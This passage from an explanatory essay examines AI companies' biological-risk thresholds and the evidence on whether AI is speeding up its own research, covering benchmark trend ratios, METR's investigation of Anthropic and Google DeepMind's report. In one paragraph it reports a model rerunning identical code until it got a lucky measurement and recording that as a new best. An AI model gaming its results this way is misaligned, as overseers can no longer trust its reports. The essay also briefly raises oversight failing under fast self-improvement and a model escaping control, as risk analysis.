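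This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if all six teams had been equally good, there was a one-in-five chance that at least two generalist teams would beat every specialist team. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead on average, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The second exercise supports the more modest conclusion that the model closes much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist on a written plan, though nobody tested whether any of the plans would work.

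Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. The model rarely had original ideas, and it sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Even so, Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams developing novel weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". It can pose this considerable added risk while staying below the threshold because CB-2 measures whether a model replaces experts, and a team that already has experts may benefit from AI without replacing anyone.

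The Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. This is plausible, since experts can spot a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills that novices lack. But no comparable laboratory trial of experts appears to exist, so the best evidence is about novices, who may be the least able to use the help.

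When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had reached CB-1, it treated the model as if it had, but it judged a borderline model to be below CB-2 and added safeguards anyway. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, passes requests for advanced biological research to an older model, and only vetted users can get the full abilities. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes keeping both thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has reduced. That would suit a danger that grows gradually, but each level would need a test at least as reliable as today's tests, which companies struggle to interpret.

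Filters also do little against the attackers who could benefit most from help with novel weapons. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined effort could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model. A state could also supply the laboratories and trained staff that the novices in the trials lacked.

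## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

The danger in hacking and biology depends on what a model can do, but in AI research the pace of progress could itself be dangerous. Most safeguards take time to prepare, and so do tests like AISI's simulated networks and Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. Suppose testers and defenders need a year to prepare for a new ability. If progress doubles in speed, that year leaves them as far behind as two years would have before.

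A feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up work on still better AI, would be much harder to keep up with than a single doubling. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to develop, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. Ten generations then take about 27 months instead of 60, and the tenth takes only 24 days. An eight-week laboratory trial would last longer than the final two generations combined. But if the first generation cuts development time by 20% and later ones cut it no further, ten generations take about 49 months, a pace existing institutions might be able to keep up with.

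If AI sharply accelerates its own development, the faster pace could itself be a new category of risk. People now oversee AI largely by studying each model before they rely on it or build the next one. That safeguard could fail if models arrive too quickly to study, even when no single model has a dangerous new ability. Handing research to AI also leaves fewer people close enough to the work to notice a problem or refuse to continue.

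Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model reaches the threshold for this danger if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration that AI causes counts, because speeding up by hiring people or buying chips doesn't create a feedback loop.

### One line before the break and another after

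Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that was well ahead of the trend in hacking. The test uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes many of the company's internal benchmarks. The index draws on about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, and researchers can estimate a model's score from whichever benchmarks it took.

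Anthropic includes only its models that scored higher than all its earlier ones, and chooses one of them as the break. It fits one straight line to the scores before the break and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means it has doubled.

| Model chosen as the break | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
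|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 barely changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so a line that starts there depends almost entirely on those two models. A line that starts at Opus 4.5 spreads the same jump over more than four months.

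Suppose, for example, that scores have been rising by 13.6 points a year and one model then scores 5.8 points above the trend. A forecaster picks a date for the break and draws a line from the old trend at that date to the new score.

| Time from the break to the new model | Slope after the break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48.4 points a year | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31.0 points a year | 2.3 |
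| 12 months | 19.4 points a year | 1.4 |

The model and the jump are the same in all three rows. A high ratio over a short period can therefore mean either that progress has sped up or that one model was unusually good. The model's lead over the old trend, measured in months, is more informative because it doesn't depend on where the later line starts. At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress.

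Those two figures for Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and it scored 1 point above the old trend line, which is less than a month ahead of the trend and within the normal scatter. If all of Anthropic's models had started improving four times as fast, Opus 4.7 should also have scored well above the line. Its score suggests that something particular to Mythos Preview, such as a larger model or more training, caused much of the jump.

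However, Opus 4.7 can't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later research, because nine days is far too short. Opus 4.7 also scored lower than Mythos Preview, so the slope test leaves it out, and a reader who saw only the ratios would miss the best evidence against a lasting change.

Anthropic said its estimate for Mythos Preview was uncertain, partly because few of its benchmarks were hard enough for the model. It also said that choosing other reasonable benchmarks could raise or lower the score.

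### Why Anthropic credited human researchers

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress, even though its models' scores had started rising faster. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. This is the most direct evidence about what caused the faster rise, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish. People may also give themselves too much credit for work they did with a tool.

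Timing was another reason, since Mythos Preview could not have helped with research that was finished before it existed. If AI had caused the bend, it would have been through older models. Any effect of Mythos Preview would appear in its successors.

Anthropic had also surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as without AI. Anthropic argued that this would not make overall progress four times as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

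Others disagree about this conversion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold productivity gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, so that pace = productivity<sup>*e*</sup>, then *e* is about 0.40 on Greenblatt's estimate and 0.19 on Anthropic's. On Anthropic's estimate, a fourfold gain would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 5.6 times on Greenblatt's estimate and 40 times on Anthropic's, so two people who agree about how useful a model is can disagree about whether it is near the threshold.

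The productivity figure was itself doubtful. In a randomised study in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that returning developers were 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the true benefit could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. It also warned that developers' own estimates of the benefit can be quite unreliable.

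Counting code raises similar problems. The Decoder reports that by the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI agents, a figure the company called "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Anthropic also admits that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

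Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model. The company's automated research tasks no longer helped with this judgment, because recent models passed almost all of them. In one attempt to make a program faster, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code until it got a lucky measurement, which it recorded as a new best. A human researcher who did this would not be trusted to work alone. In an outside test, though, the model rediscovered four of the five main ideas in an unpublished piece of AI research, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

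Anthropic was probably right about April, but it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. METR (2026) had found the company's previous risk report, from February, inadequately supported. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all the research itself.

### Choosing between straight lines and curves

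Fitting two lines assumes that the pace changed once. If AI is speeding up its own development, the trend should keep getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight possible shapes for the trend.

| Shape | Meaning for the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | It has stayed the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | It changed when reasoning models arrived, possibly with a jump |
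| A line that may bend once, wherever the data suggest | It may have changed at some date |
| Four curves, from slightly to steeply accelerating | It keeps rising |
| A hyperbola | It rises without limit as a particular date approaches |

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, even when it is only fitting noise. Epoch AI therefore hid the later results, fitted each shape to the earlier ones, and measured how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one more result to the early data and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a single model from the data would change which shape predicted best.

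Epoch AI applied the test to the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The best fit was a separate line for reasoning models. These models brought an immediate jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

This is good evidence of a break in rate, but not of a feedback loop. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data were not enough to tell whether the pace had changed once or was still rising. Reasoning models arrived together with other changes, including more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and all three accelerating measures concentrate on these fields.

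Results on the WeirdML benchmark followed a single straight line over time. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the rate of progress.

Combining data from several companies can also create a bend in the trend when no company has accelerated. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share increased, the combined revenue growth of leading AI companies rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. A graph of the best AI model at each date can mislead in the same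 way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one. Measuring a single company avoids this problem.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

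On Anthropic's version of the ECI, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. This is much stronger evidence than the ratios for Mythos Preview, because the trend line for the later period covers a whole year.

The unreleased models don't fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and had long expected faster progress, concedes that the public models alone could fit that pattern. Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Adding new models raised the estimate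 to 1.9 from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published shortly before.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused Anthropic's speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is less than a doubling, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be above or below two. METR also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of how it built Mythos Preview.

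Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, those who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under the two conversions above, a 12-fold gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6 or 2.7, one below METR's estimate and the other above it. This agreement is only rough support for the estimate, since METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

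METR listed reasons it might have overestimated or underestimated the acceleration. Its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated gains in real use.

Readers can't fully check any of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even METR and Anthropic researchers who saw that evidence were unsure how to interpret it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes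 would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable concern if speed is the danger, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they give it access to their models. It was also willing to criticise Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's researchers had also expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, but the evidence changed their minds.

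METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. Its researchers had also heard that AI was still mainly assisting human researchers, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself.

### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remarks

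In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, reported no significant acceleration of its own AI research and rated the risk as low for the time being. According to the Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an internal index built from 92 benchmarks had risen by 0.118 points a month since the start of April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant.

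The later rate was still 1.3 times the earlier one. The increase wasn't statistically significant, which could mean either that nothing changed or that half a year of data is too little to detect a modest change. The 1.3 ratio also matches the lower end of METR's range for Anthropic, although the two companies use different indexes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

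The report also shows why the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of automation. AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, yet by September developers had handed only 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI agents, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to revise or contribute to the other 88%. They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training had gone wrong.

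Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more excited in an interview on 30 November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop their successors, had sped up development and improved performance. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that Google would keep people overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control.

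The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. AI can help with almost every step of building a model without changing the long-term rate of progress, particularly if progress is also getting harder. Google had also released newer models between the October report and the interview. But an interview about a company's success is weaker evidence than an index, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up, so the interview justifies measuring again but not discarding the October result.

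Anthropic may also have accelerated when Google DeepMind did not. The companies have different models, use them differently and started from different rates of progress, so an estimate for one company is a poor guide to the whole industry. An industry-wide average could hide a feedback loop that was starting at one company.

### A threshold met before the evidence was complete

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November and had to describe its risks to investors. Its draft prospectus said the company might soon meet its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November, Anthropic revised the draft to say it had already met the threshold. It based this judgement on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build next, not on how its current models had performed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this revision with the system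 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, in which Anthropic said the model had probably not met the threshold.

Both statements can be true, because one is about a single released model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The distinction also follows from Anthropic's argument in April that past scores reflect the help researchers got from older models. A company that waited to observe a full year of doubled progress would have made two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate by the time it acted.

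Acting on a forecast makes a false alarm more likely, but a company can remove precautions if the acceleration doesn't continue. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't test a forecast against results that don't exist yet, and they can't see most of the evidence behind this one. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than Anthropic and thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is plausible, since METR's central estimate was a doubling and METR attributed most of the increase to AI. But by METR's figures, AI's share falls slightly short of the threshold, so the case for Anthropic's decision doesn't depend on the threshold being exact.

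### Adoption as a speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that faster AI research would transform the world equally fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it. Most effects on society come from adoption, which depends on training, trust, regulation and how organisations work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned their buildings and production around them.

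Suppose a new AI method takes one year to invent, two years to become a reliable product and seven years to come into wide use. Doubling the speed of research would save six months out of the ten years, and even instant research would save only one year.

Faster research doesn't easily remove the other delays, because developers learn much of what they need to know about a product from its use. A hospital can't use a benchmark to learn how often a diagnostic system harms patients, and it has good reason to start with a small trial. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which gives people time to find problems and respond. They also doubt that success on tests translates directly into success at a real job. METR's finding is compatible with this, since it covers well-specified tasks and METR was less sure about broader ones.

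Research has physical limits too. According to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that shortages of memory chips were limiting how fast AI could advance. He added that companies had to divide their computers between training new models and serving customers, and that they now kept more research private, which slowed the spread of ideas. Such limits could weaken a feedback loop, since AI can write experiments faster than companies can find the chips to run them.

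But AI companies can adopt their own models quickly. They can use them before anyone else and soon see whether an experiment raises a benchmark score, without having to persuade a hospital or redesign a factory. If METR is right, chips and private research had not prevented a doubling at Anthropic by October. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the rest of the economy, but the danger to oversight begins inside AI companies.

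Some harms also don't require wide adoption. A criminal group needs only one copy of a capable model, doesn't have to satisfy a regulator, and has little reason to test for harm to others. A model that escaped its developer's control could do harm without having any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that attackers still have to get past defences in the outside world, and that defenders can use AI too. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to make every model incapable of misuse. Their advice is sensible, and much of it would help whether or not AI research accelerates.

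But their own argument suggests that resilience will take time. Hospitals and power companies can be as slow to adopt a new defence as any other technology, and the US government gave itself until 2035 to finish replacing its encryption. Slow adoption would protect people from badly tested AI products but could also leave them with old defences against attackers who use the newest models.
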